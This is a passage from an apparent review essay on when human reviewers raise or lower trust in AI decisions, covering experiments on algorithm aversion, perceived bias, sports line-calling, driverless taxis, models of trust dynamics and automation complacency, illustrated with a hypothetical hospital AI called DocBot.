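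| Nagtegaal | Evaluated the AI's output as advice | Human alone | Fairer procedure for simple tasks |
| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Worked with the AI as part of a hybrid decision-maker | Full automation | Higher ability and benevolence |
| Aoki | Remained in the decision loop, as participants were assured | Human and AI without the assurance | Higher trust |

The first three human reviewers corrected the AI's output. In the other studies, the human had a larger part in the decision, or participants at least had reason to think so. Yurrita and colleagues described the human in a hybrid as weighing the AI's output alongside their own knowledge and judgement. Schaffernak's second experiment fits this pattern too, because a doctor who has formed her own view before seeing the AI's is harder to mistake for someone who just approves its output.

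If this explanation is right, BetterTogether would gain little trust by announcing that doctors check DocBot's plans. It would gain more if patients knew that its doctors examined them and formed a view before consulting DocBot.

This explanation fits the result for administrative AI less well. People trusted physicians less for using AI to handle paperwork, even though such software takes over none of their medical decisions. Some may simply dislike AI or see its use as a sign of a hurried or impersonal practice, and a reviewer's role would not change either reaction.

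The grouping also comes from comparing studies that differed in other ways. They covered loans, rentals, management, nursing care and medical advice, and some measured fairness while others measured trust. Schaffernak came closest to varying the role while keeping the decision the same, by changing the timing of one doctor's work. A better test would use one system and one decision, and randomly assign participants to be told that an official supervises the system, receives its advice or decides before seeing its answer. The descriptions would have to give each official the same time and authority, since people may otherwise assume that the official who decides is more senior.

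### Why a reviewer might raise trust

People may expect a reviewer to catch errors. In the holiday-rental study, participants who rated the decision-maker higher on ability or integrity also rated the process as fairer, and a statistical analysis suggested that each perception accounted for part of the hybrid's advantage. However, participants gave all these ratings after reading one short scenario, so someone who liked the process for another reason might have rated everything higher.

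In their written answers, Schaffernak's participants worried that a wrong suggestion from the AI would bias the doctor, and said that an independent doctor could strengthen their trust. They were describing automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Catching errors cannot be the only reason people want a human involved, because some want one even when that means more errors. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes a survey by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40 per cent of people signed up for a diagnosis from a human provider and 26 per cent for one from AI. Most preferred the human even when this meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis.

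Such people may want someone to consider their particular circumstances. Longoni and colleagues used the term "uniqueness neglect" for the belief that algorithms fail to do this. Schaffernak's participants expressed this belief more strongly when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features. The type of decision also matters. Biały and colleagues described a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at scheduling and assigning work. They considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, partly because they thought algorithms lacked intuition.

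Having someone listen to them can make people more willing to use AI, even if that person doesn't review the AI's decisions. In an American experiment reported in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, people chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic. They were more likely to choose the AI clinic if its staff promised to listen carefully to their lifestyle, values and goals (odds ratio 1.27). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the chance of choosing AI from 50 to about 56 per cent. Evidence that the AI was more accurate than specialists had a larger effect, raising that chance from 50 to about 60 per cent.

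Attention to individuals also makes decisions less consistent. Yurrita and colleagues' loan study found a tension between a standard process based on facts and one that takes personal circumstances into account. An official who can make an exception for one applicant can refuse it to the next, and people who expect prejudice may prefer that nobody has this power.

A third possible benefit of a reviewer is that they can explain the decision. A doctor can tell a patient why she needs a drug and answer her questions. But in the loan study, an explanation improved people's views of how fairly the process informed them, whether or not a human oversaw the decision. If patients value the doctor mainly for explanations, a hospital could provide part of that benefit in writing.

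People may also want someone to be accountable for mistakes. None of the experiments varied who would take the blame, so they provide the least evidence about this motive. A reviewer might make responsibility less clear, as Schaffernak noted of hybrid decisions in general. If one of BetterTogether's doctors approves a harmful plan, she can blame DocBot and the developer can blame her. At AutoMedica, patients would at least know that no doctor had approved the plan.

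Finally, Yurrita and colleagues cited earlier research that attributed the preference for human deciders partly to a belief that people are easier than algorithms to persuade to decide in one's favour. Their loan study supports this idea indirectly, because the right to contest a decision improved views of the procedure while human oversight did not. A reviewer may check a file without contacting the applicant, whereas an appeal lets the applicant argue her case. Participants could still rate their voice and influence poorly when the process included an appeal, so a formal right may not be enough.

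*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related argument that discussions of human oversight focus too much on the person operating the system. On this view, the test should be whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help reshape it. A reviewer whom the applicant cannot reach would do little to make that possible, however careful the review. The argument would also explain why so many people in the Johns Hopkins poll wanted a right to deal with a person, since an applicant can use that right but has no part in a check made without contacting her.

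### What people would give up for a reviewer

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between features such as accuracy, human involvement and government approval, which they could ask for all at once in a poll. Researchers describe two options that differ at random in several features, and the participant picks one. She may have to give up a doctor to get a better AI, or accept a worse AI to keep the doctor. As Ana Bracic explained in University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, this method captures people's choices instead of what they say is important in the abstract.

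In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each. In one pair, the first visit offered a clinician and an AI that was better than a specialist but not approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The second offered an FDA-approved AI about as good as a general practitioner, with no clinician.

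The researchers estimated the effect of a clinician by comparing how often people chose visits with and without one, averaging over every other feature. The difference was 18.4 percentage points. Since people chose exactly half of all visits, this means they chose roughly 59 per cent of those with a clinician and 41 per cent of those without.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
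|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
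| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 points |

The University of Michigan's summary that accuracy outweighed every other attribute holds only over the full range that the researchers offered, which started with an AI worse than a general practitioner. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, improving it until it beats specialists adds 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points from having a clinician present. To please these respondents, a hospital would therefore do best to replace an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, but if its AI is already as good as one, it might do better to keep a clinician present.

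The experiment also suggests that people's trust depends on the whole arrangement, not just the model. Respondents already knew how well the AI performed when they saw whether a regulator had approved it, but approval still affected their choices, as did the clinician and the local hospital's certificate. Their ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed nearly the same pattern. This is better evidence than the interviews and polls provide, although respondents may have treated approval as a reason to believe the performance claim.

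The clinician's effect is hard to interpret because the description said only that she was present during the visit, not that she reviewed the AI's diagnosis or could overrule it. Some respondents may have wanted her to catch mistakes, and others to examine the rash or talk to them about it. Showing the visits in pairs may also have increased the effect, as it seems to have done for complex decisions in Nagtegaal's study.

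Bracic and colleagues told respondents that every visit cost the same, so their results cannot show whether people would pay for a clinician. Horvath and colleagues included cost in *Citizens' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Public Services* (2023), a conjoint experiment on how governments process permit applications. Respondents gave more weight to accuracy and cost than to human involvement. People may care less about meeting an official than about seeing a doctor, so this result may not apply to medical visits. Still, a survey that asks only whether people want a human to review their application does not show whether they would pay a higher fee for it.

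## When removing humans raises trust and when it lowers it

A patient who has been to BetterTogether may remember a doctor who took her pain seriously, or one who didn't. Taking the doctor out of the decision removes his skill and kindness, but also his prejudices and bad moods. So whether she would trust AutoMedica more depends on what she expects of both this doctor and DocBot.

Researchers have measured people's reactions to replacing a human with a machine as trust, preference or fairness, and the results can differ depending on which they measure. Preference is a choice between two options, while fairness is a judgement about how a decision is made. A driver may prefer a traffic camera to a police officer because a camera cannot search her car, but still think the fine is unfair and trust neither the camera nor the city that installed it.

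### When people suspect the human of bias

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, compared attitudes toward police officers and a traffic camera, varying only the officers' race. Participants read a fictional news story about a city that could either post officers or install a camera to stop drivers running red lights at a dangerous junction. A photograph with the story showed either two Black officers or two white officers. Participants rated how fair each option was and how much they favoured it.

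According to Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a French-language summary of the experiment, 43 per cent of Black respondents preferred the camera when the officers in the photograph were Black, and 59 per cent when they were white. White respondents' answers did not differ significantly between the two photographs. Only 116 of the 394 participants were Black, so if about half of them saw each photograph, the 16-point gap amounts to roughly nine people.

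The camera could appeal to these respondents because it applies the same rule to every car and spares the driver an encounter with an officer. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36 per cent ranked the likelihood of being searched among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw Black officers. Some of them may have cared more about what could happen after an officer stops a driver than about who decides that the driver ran the light.

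In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in medicine. They asked people to imagine having severe shortness of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic and choosing between two hospitals short of supplies, one where a doctor decided which patients had priority and one where an algorithm did. In each study, some participants, chosen at random, first read true information about unequal rates of infection or death. In the first three studies, people answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's). In the fourth, they had to pick one.

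| Study | People analysed | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, race | 1,060 | 2.04 | 2.77 |
| Singapore, social class | 416 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| United States, race | 483 | 2.03 | 2.39 |
| United States, race and ethnicity | 860 | 18.8% chose the algorithm | 26.0% chose the algorithm |

The information moved people towards the algorithm in all four studies, and the shift tended to be largest among those with most to fear from unequal treatment. In the first study, Black participants' average rose from 2.02 to 3.09, while white participants' rose from 2.06 to 2.40. In Singapore, the effect appeared among students who placed themselves low on the social ladder but not among those who placed themselves high. The two later American studies showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either.

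Most people still preferred the doctor. In the American studies, every racial group's average fell below the scale's midpoint of 3, except that of Black participants in the first study, which was close to it. In the fourth study, 33 per cent of Black, Latino and Indigenous participants who had read about unequal death rates chose the algorithm, and the rest chose the doctor.

The later results are also less certain than they appear in the table. Bigman and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks, as they had announced in advance for the third and fourth studies. When they included everyone in those two studies, the effect of the information was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.086 and p = 0.073).

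Participants in the first study read that white doctors tend to underdiagnose African American patients, but read nothing about the algorithm's record. Bigman and colleagues cited a real algorithm for selecting patients for special treatment that systematically underdiagnosed Black people. Someone who read about both might have no reason to switch hospitals. In the Singapore study and the fourth study, however, participants moved towards the algorithm without reading anything about biased doctors.

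These studies are weaker evidence about trust than about preference. In the third study, Black participants who had read about unequal deaths expressed less respect for doctors' authority, but this difference explained only about 0.06 of the 0.55-point increase in their preference for the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues also measured trust in physicians as a possible explanation and found no significant result.

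### When suspicion only closes the gap

People who distrust an official do not always prefer a machine. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked 970 American adults to imagine that their welfare application was under review. Each participant chose one reviewer from each of three pairs. The reviewers were either algorithms or government employees of different races and genders, and they had different amounts of training.

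Participants were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose a government employee than an algorithm. Training had a larger effect. Compared with less than one year of training, five to six years added 29.8 points and one to four years added 15.9. A claimant might therefore object less to replacing a new official with an algorithm than to replacing an experienced one.

In Gaozhao and Wright's experiment, participants from racial minorities had no clear preference between AI and officials from outside their own group. In Miller and Keiser's, most Black respondents who saw white officers preferred the camera. They may have had more to fear from the human, because a police officer can stop and search a driver, whereas the reviewer in the other experiment only checked eligibility and whether the form was complete. Gaozhao and Wright's participants also expected AI to be more efficient than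 officials but less able to apply equity, so a minority applicant who doubted an official's fairness had reason to doubt the algorithm's as well.

*How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022) found a similar pattern when measuring trust directly. In supportive workplaces, people trusted algorithmic managers less than human ones and saw them as less benevolent. In abusive workplaces, they distrusted both equally. On this evidence, an employer who replaced a bullying manager with software would neither lose nor gain trust. People may reasonably assume that a company that tolerates bullying will also choose or configure its software badly.

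Corruption gives people another reason to want a human removed, because a program that ranks claims can't be bribed as a clerk can. But the experiments above varied race, class and abuse, so applying their results to corruption is an extrapolation. The benefit of removing the clerk also depends on who controls the program. If the clerk's corrupt superior can change its settings, automation may only move the bribery to the superior's office, where claimants are less likely to see it.

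### Preferring a machine without trusting it

People sometimes choose a machine over a human even when they do not suspect the human of bias. In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for deciding how to redistribute money between people. Chugunova and Luhan had considered impartiality as a possible explanation, but concern about biased decisions did not drive the preference.

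Participants nevertheless viewed human decisions more favourably. A benefits agency that asked claimants in advance might therefore find majority support for automation, then receive more complaints once the decisions arrived. Until a decision arrives, claimants have no actual payment to judge and can only compare human and automated decision-makers in general.

The title *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) makes a stronger causal claim than the study can support. The researchers asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance in 30 situations. Students chose adults 35 per cent of the time, AI 28 per cent and peers 25 per cent.

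Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then examined three situations in which students mostly chose AI. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. The researchers called this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other people rely on AI instead because it seems more neutral or competent.

However, their statistical models predicted who would choose AI only slightly better than guessing. Given one student who chose AI and one who did not, the models would correctly identify which was which 54 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The study also did not change anyone's trust in people, so it cannot show that distrust caused students to choose AI. The type of question seems to have mattered more. Students chose AI 74 per cent of the time in one group of nine situations, which the researchers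 described as mainly factual. They could prefer to ask a chatbot for a fact, such as when the light bulb was invented, without having lost trust in people.

People may also tolerate unfairness from a machine that they would condemn in a person. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports experiments in which people judged humans more harshly than machines in scenarios involving unfairness, mostly because they attributed different intentions to each. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues examined the same question in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. An employer who automates hiring could face less anger without treating women any better. Less outrage does not imply more trust, since a rejected applicant may feel no anger at a program and still refuse to apply again.

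### When the task seems to need a person

People weigh their suspicion of a human against their ideas about what work a machine can do. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* summarises research by Castelo and colleagues, who found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks they see as subjective. Objective tasks involve measurable facts, while subjective ones are open to interpretation and depend on opinion or intuition. Min Kyung Lee's results on scheduling and hiring fit this distinction.

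Whether removing humans raises or lowers trust depends on how people see the task, and one system may do both kinds of task. DocBot might calculate a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, then recommend whether a frail 85-year-old should continue chemotherapy. Patients could accept the calculation without a doctor but object to the recommendation, even if DocBot were equally accurate at both. The recommendation depends on how much discomfort the patient would accept for a few more months of life, and a program that had never asked her could easily seem to be deciding that for her. Longoni and colleagues called this worry "uniqueness neglect".

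*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports the largest direct test of trust across several kinds of task, a preregistered experiment within a Hungarian online survey of 2,100 people. Participants considered hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other about decisions supported by AI-based automated decision-making. People considered the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every area except financial investment.

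The distinction between objective and subjective tasks explains only part of this result. It fits hiring, which involves judging a person, and investment, which can be judged by its return. But transport also has measurable results, such as whether a vehicle arrives without a crash, and people still trusted human involvement more there, perhaps because of the physical danger. In investment, unlike the other areas, people may suspect human advisers of selling whatever earns them a commission. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

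A good understanding of AI, few privacy concerns and an open personality could each reduce the loss of trust. The second group read about decisions "supported" by AI, so some participants may have imagined that a person was still involved. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly people would react to a decision made without a human.

Some tasks also seem to require moral standing, which is different from skill. A prisoner who asks for parole may want to address someone entitled to forgive him or hold him to account, and a more accurate program would not meet that wish. The program could still appeal to him if he expects the parole board to be prejudiced. Bigman and colleagues' hospital choice gives some idea of how such a conflict might turn out, because deciding who gets scarce treatment is both a medical and a moral task. In that study, 81 per cent of participants chose the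 doctor when they had no information about unequal death rates, and 74 per cent did when they had it. Suspicion of unequal treatment changed some people's choice, but most still preferred a human.

Trust also depends on the institution in charge. Biały and colleagues observed that people tend to be more supportive of AI when it seems to add to human abilities, as in diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. Miller and Keiser's study is an apparent exception, because many Black respondents preferred a surveillance camera to police officers at the same junction. The same people might have opposed the camera if the alternative had been no enforcement.

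### Line calls in tennis and strike calls in baseball

Professional sport offers a rare chance to compare full automation with human decisions that players can appeal to a machine, and Wimbledon has used both. For years, line judges called whether a ball was in or out, and players could challenge a limited number of calls, which a ball-tracking system settled. In 2025 the tournament replaced its line judges with electronic calling on every court, although an umpire still presided over each match.

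The new arrangement failed publicly during a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova. An operator had accidentally switched off ball tracking on part of the court. When a shot by Kartal landed out, the system made no call, and the umpire had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova would have won the game if the shot had been called out. She lost it instead, and complained afterwards that the game had been stolen from her. The organisers apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking by hand.

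After the tournament removed its line judges, calls still depended on a person in a control room, where the players could not see his mistake. A line judge would probably have called the ball out, and under the old system Pavlyuchenkova could have challenged a wrong call. In 2025 the umpire in front of her did not overturn the result. Players had therefore lost, among other things, a quick way to correct an error, which the tournament could have kept without employing line judges.

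In Major League Baseball's 2026 season, the umpire behind home plate still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call. Cameras then determine whether the pitch passed through the strike zone. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if the call is overturned.

The challenge system reverses the usual form of human oversight, because the machine checks the human, and only when a player asks. Most of the umpire's errors can still stand, since a team that has used up its challenges has to accept the next bad call. Full automation could correct more errors, but the challenge system lets the people affected by the calls choose which ones to have reviewed, and the umpire can carry on if the cameras fail.

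Neither sport provides a controlled measurement of trust. A failure at Wimbledon gets worldwide attention, while nobody reports the thousands of other balls the system called correctly. Tennis and baseball also differ in their rules and traditions, so we would learn little about the technology by comparing complaints between them.

The lesson for AI is also limited because these systems measure physical facts, such as where a ball landed. Players can dispute the accuracy of a measurement, but they agree on what the system is supposed to measure. In medicine, two doctors who know every relevant fact may still disagree about whether a patient should have surgery. Hiring presents a similar difficulty, because an employer has to decide what makes a good candidate before any system can measure it.

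### Driverless taxis

Companies such as Waymo run driverless taxis in American cities, which removes the human driver from a task in which a mistake can kill. Remote staff can still assist a car that gets stuck. Riders are likely to trust the service more than non-riders do, but that difference can't show that riding increased their trust.

Self-selection can make it look as if riding in driverless cars raises trust in them. Suppose that 20 per cent of a city's residents trust the cars before the service begins, and only they ever use it. A later survey would show that all riders trust the cars and no other residents do, even if nobody had changed their mind. Riders who had a frightening first trip might also stop using the service, and a survey of current customers would miss them. Researchers could test the effect better by offering free rides to a random half of the people who had never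 ridden in a driverless car, then comparing trust between everyone who was offered a ride and everyone who was not. Counting those who declined the offer would keep the two groups comparable.

Orbán and Stefkovics's result for transport avoids this problem because they assigned people to descriptions at random. But it has the opposite weakness, because the participants were judging a hypothetical decision and most had probably never been in a driverless taxi. Their lower trust shows how people react to the idea of automated transport, but not how they would feel after a month of uneventful journeys.

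A woman travelling alone at night may choose a driverless taxi because she worries about harassment by a driver, much as some of Miller and Keiser's respondents may have preferred a camera because it could not search them. She might still think that a careful human drives better. If so, her choice is evidence that she prefers to ride without a driver, but only weak evidence that she trusts the software.

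Pedestrians and cyclists share the road with driverless taxis without having chosen to. They get none of the privacy or convenience that may attract passengers, and they cannot avoid the risk by booking a different taxi. Ridership figures do not measure their trust, so a city that wants to know whether removing drivers has made the public more trusting would have to ask pedestrians and cyclists separately.

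### Conditions, effects and evidence

| Condition | Effect of removing the human | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People suspect the human of racial or class bias | Preference for the machine rises, most clearly among those at risk, but often remains below half | Moderate for preference: Miller and Keiser and four studies by Bigman and colleagues. Weak for trust |
| A welfare official belongs to a different group from a minority applicant | No clear preference either way | Limited: one experiment by Gaozhao and Wright |
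| The human manager works in an abusive workplace | No gain or loss of trust | Limited: Li and Bitterly |
| People suspect the human of corruption | Trust may rise if corrupt officials cannot control the machine | Weak: inferred from the studies of bias |
| Someone has little trust in people generally | More likely to choose AI as an adviser | Very weak: 55 students, with no test of cause |
| The task seems subjective | Trust and use fall | Moderate: Castelo and colleagues, supported by Lee's experiment |
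| The decision concerns diagnosis, hiring or transport | Trust falls | Moderate: one large preregistered experiment, using hypothetical decisions |
| The decision concerns financial investment | No advantage for human involvement | Limited: one result from the same experiment |
| The machine measures a physical fact, as in line calls | Probably depends on how well it works and whether someone can correct a failure | Weak: individual cases without a measure of trust |
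| A passenger chooses a driverless taxi | Unclear, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride | Weak: self-selection |

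## How a record of reliability changes trust and checking

Most participants in the experiments described so far judged a system they had never used. A doctor at BetterTogether reads DocBot's plans every working day, so her trust can rise or fall with its record. That trust affects how closely she reads the next plan, and therefore how many of DocBot's errors she finds.

### How successes and failures change trust

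Lee and Moray studied this process in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose pumps they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually. Lee and Moray could estimate a participant's current trust from their previous trust, how well the task was going and whether a fault had occurred. In a 1994 follow-up, they found that operators tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant.

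*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a feedback loop in which successes build trust and a stronger one in which failures reduce it.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these findings into a formula. Their model uses a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Its mean is the predicted level of trust:

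trust = α / (α + β)

α stands for the evidence in the system's favour and β for the evidence against it. Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β describe the person's attitude before she has seen the system work.

Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor starts with α = β = 1 and that a failure weighs five times as much as a success (w_s = 1, w_f = 5).

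| Point in DocBot's record | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first plan | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 21 | 1 | 0.95 |
| After one failure | 21 | 6 | 0.78 |
| After 105 further successes | 126 | 6 | 0.95 |

One failure undoes about two-fifths of the trust that 20 successes had built, but DocBot needs 105 more successes to restore it. This is partly because failures have more weight than successes, and partly because someone whose trust is already close to 1 has little room to trust more and a lot of room to trust less. Even if failures and successes had equal weight, trust would fall to 0.91 and take 21 successes to recover.

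A second failure at the end of the table would lower trust only to 0.92, because the doctor now has far more evidence to set it against. In the long run, her trust settles at a level that depends on how often DocBot is right (r) and on the two weights:

long-run trust = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With the weights above, her trust settles at 0.79 for a system that is right 95 per cent of the time and at 0.95 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. If she gave successes and failures equal weight, it would settle at r.

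Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' automated threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

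The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called some participants "oscillators" because their trust swung widely throughout, and others "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people almost always reported very low trust. Some of a hospital's doctors may therefore never come to trust DocBot, however good its record.

Guo and Yang also assumed that the system's reliability never changes, which is often false of software. Suppose the doctor has seen 1,000 plans, of which 950 were right, and her trust is 0.79. An update then lowers DocBot's accuracy to 80 per cent. Under their model, her trust falls to 0.75 after 100 more plans, although it would eventually settle at 0.44. Real doctors may notice a run of errors sooner, but the example shows how a long record can make trust slow to respond when the system changes. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has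 low specificity over time.

### Which errors cost the most trust

The Beta model counts every failure equally, but people are less forgiving of some errors than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lost more trust in an automated aid when it failed on tasks they could easily do themselves. If DocBot misses a rare disease, the doctor may think she would have missed it too. If it prescribes penicillin to a patient whose file lists a penicillin allergy, she may doubt its other recommendations.

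Her reasoning would be sound for a human colleague, since a doctor who overlooks an obvious allergy is probably careless with harder cases too. It is less reliable for software, which can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at tasks they find hard. She may therefore lose too much trust in DocBot's cancer plans after an allergy error, and too little after an error that only a specialist would recognise.

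The timing of an error matters too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cited research in which early mistakes made people sceptical of an algorithm and less willing to rely on it later. One possible reason is that a doctor who sees DocBot fail in her first week may stop consulting it, and so never see the successes that would have restored her trust. In Guo and Yang's model, by contrast, the order of events does not affect final trust, so 20 successes and one failure give a trust level of 0.78 whether the failure came first or last.

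A new user may also have an accuracy figure from the developer. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they saw, and that the effect of the stated figure could change once they had watched the model perform. The doctor might therefore rely heavily on a developer's claim of 95 per cent accuracy on her first day, but much less after she has read 200 plans. Her own experience is not always the better guide, however, because 20 plans are too few to distinguish a system that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent of the time.

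### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, participants chose whether to base their earnings on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

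*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that allowing larger adjustments made little difference. On this evidence, BetterTogether's doctors might use DocBot more readily because they can edit its plans, though their edits could make the plans worse.

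Later experiments have not always found aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) found that seeing outcomes, which reveals the AI's mistakes as well as its successes, made people rely on it more.

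Ahn and colleagues ran two online experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. They then saw an AI's predictions for the same couples and could revise their own. Some participants learned after each revision what the couple had decided, and some saw charts of the factors behind the AI's predictions.

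The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their predictions towards the AI's. Someone who first said 30 per cent, saw the AI's 70 per cent and moved to 50 scored 0.5. Learning the outcomes raised this score by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had a smaller, unreliable effect. Neither made people's predictions much more accurate.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies gave participants different choices. In the 2015 experiments, participants had to choose between the algorithm and a human, so anyone bothered by the algorithm's mistakes could only reject it. Ahn and colleagues let participants move part of the way toward the AI's prediction, much as the 2018 study let them adjust the algorithm's forecasts. Ahn and colleagues' AI was also more accurate than people on average at predicting second dates, and participants who saw the outcomes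 could have noticed this.

### How trust reduces checking

Reading every plan closely takes time, and the doctor finds fewer errors in that time as DocBot improves. If a careful check takes two minutes and one plan in ten is wrong, she spends 20 minutes for each error she finds. If one plan in a hundred is wrong, she spends 200. It is therefore sensible to check somewhat less, especially if she spends the time on patients instead. Complacency means cutting back on checks more than the system's reliability and the seriousness of its errors justify.

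Bainbridge described a more basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. They also lose skills they do not practise, although they may need more skill than usual when the automation fails. A doctor who has spent two years approving DocBot's plans has written few of her own, and the plans DocBot gets wrong may be ones that need an experienced planner.

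Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained complacency mainly as a matter of attention. It occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for the operator's attention. An operator who has learned that the automation works shifts her attention to whatever seems to need it more. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it.

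In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants in a flight simulation had to notice when an automated monitoring system missed an engine fault. They caught far fewer of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They had no such difficulty when monitoring the engine was their only task.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early cases in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in a simulator, and incorrect output from a computer aid led radiologists to miss cancers.

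The harm a failure does also depends on how much of the work the system has taken over. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance and lowered workload while the system worked, but people had a poorer grasp of the situation and coped worse when the system failed. These losses were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

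DocBot could be on either side of that boundary. If it listed a patient's relevant test results, the doctor would still have to choose a treatment, and she might notice that a result was missing. If it gave her a finished plan, she could skip that step. That would probably save her more time on most days, but she would be less prepared when the plan was wrong.

### Overruling a system that is usually right

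Reviewers can reject too much of a system's advice, as well as accept too much out of complacency. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) described insufficient reliance on alarm systems as a common problem that lowers performance. When a system is more accurate than the person using it, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025) addressed this pattern in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind reports it in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and matching faces to photographs.

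The article gives three reasons why people overrule systems that perform better than they do. The first is that they want to contribute. A doctor who is legally and ethically responsible for a plan may feel that simply approving it is wrong, even when her changes are more likely to harm than help. The second is that people underestimate the system, acting as if its accuracy were lower than the figures they have seen. The third is that they may dismiss advice from an AI that they would have accepted from a human.

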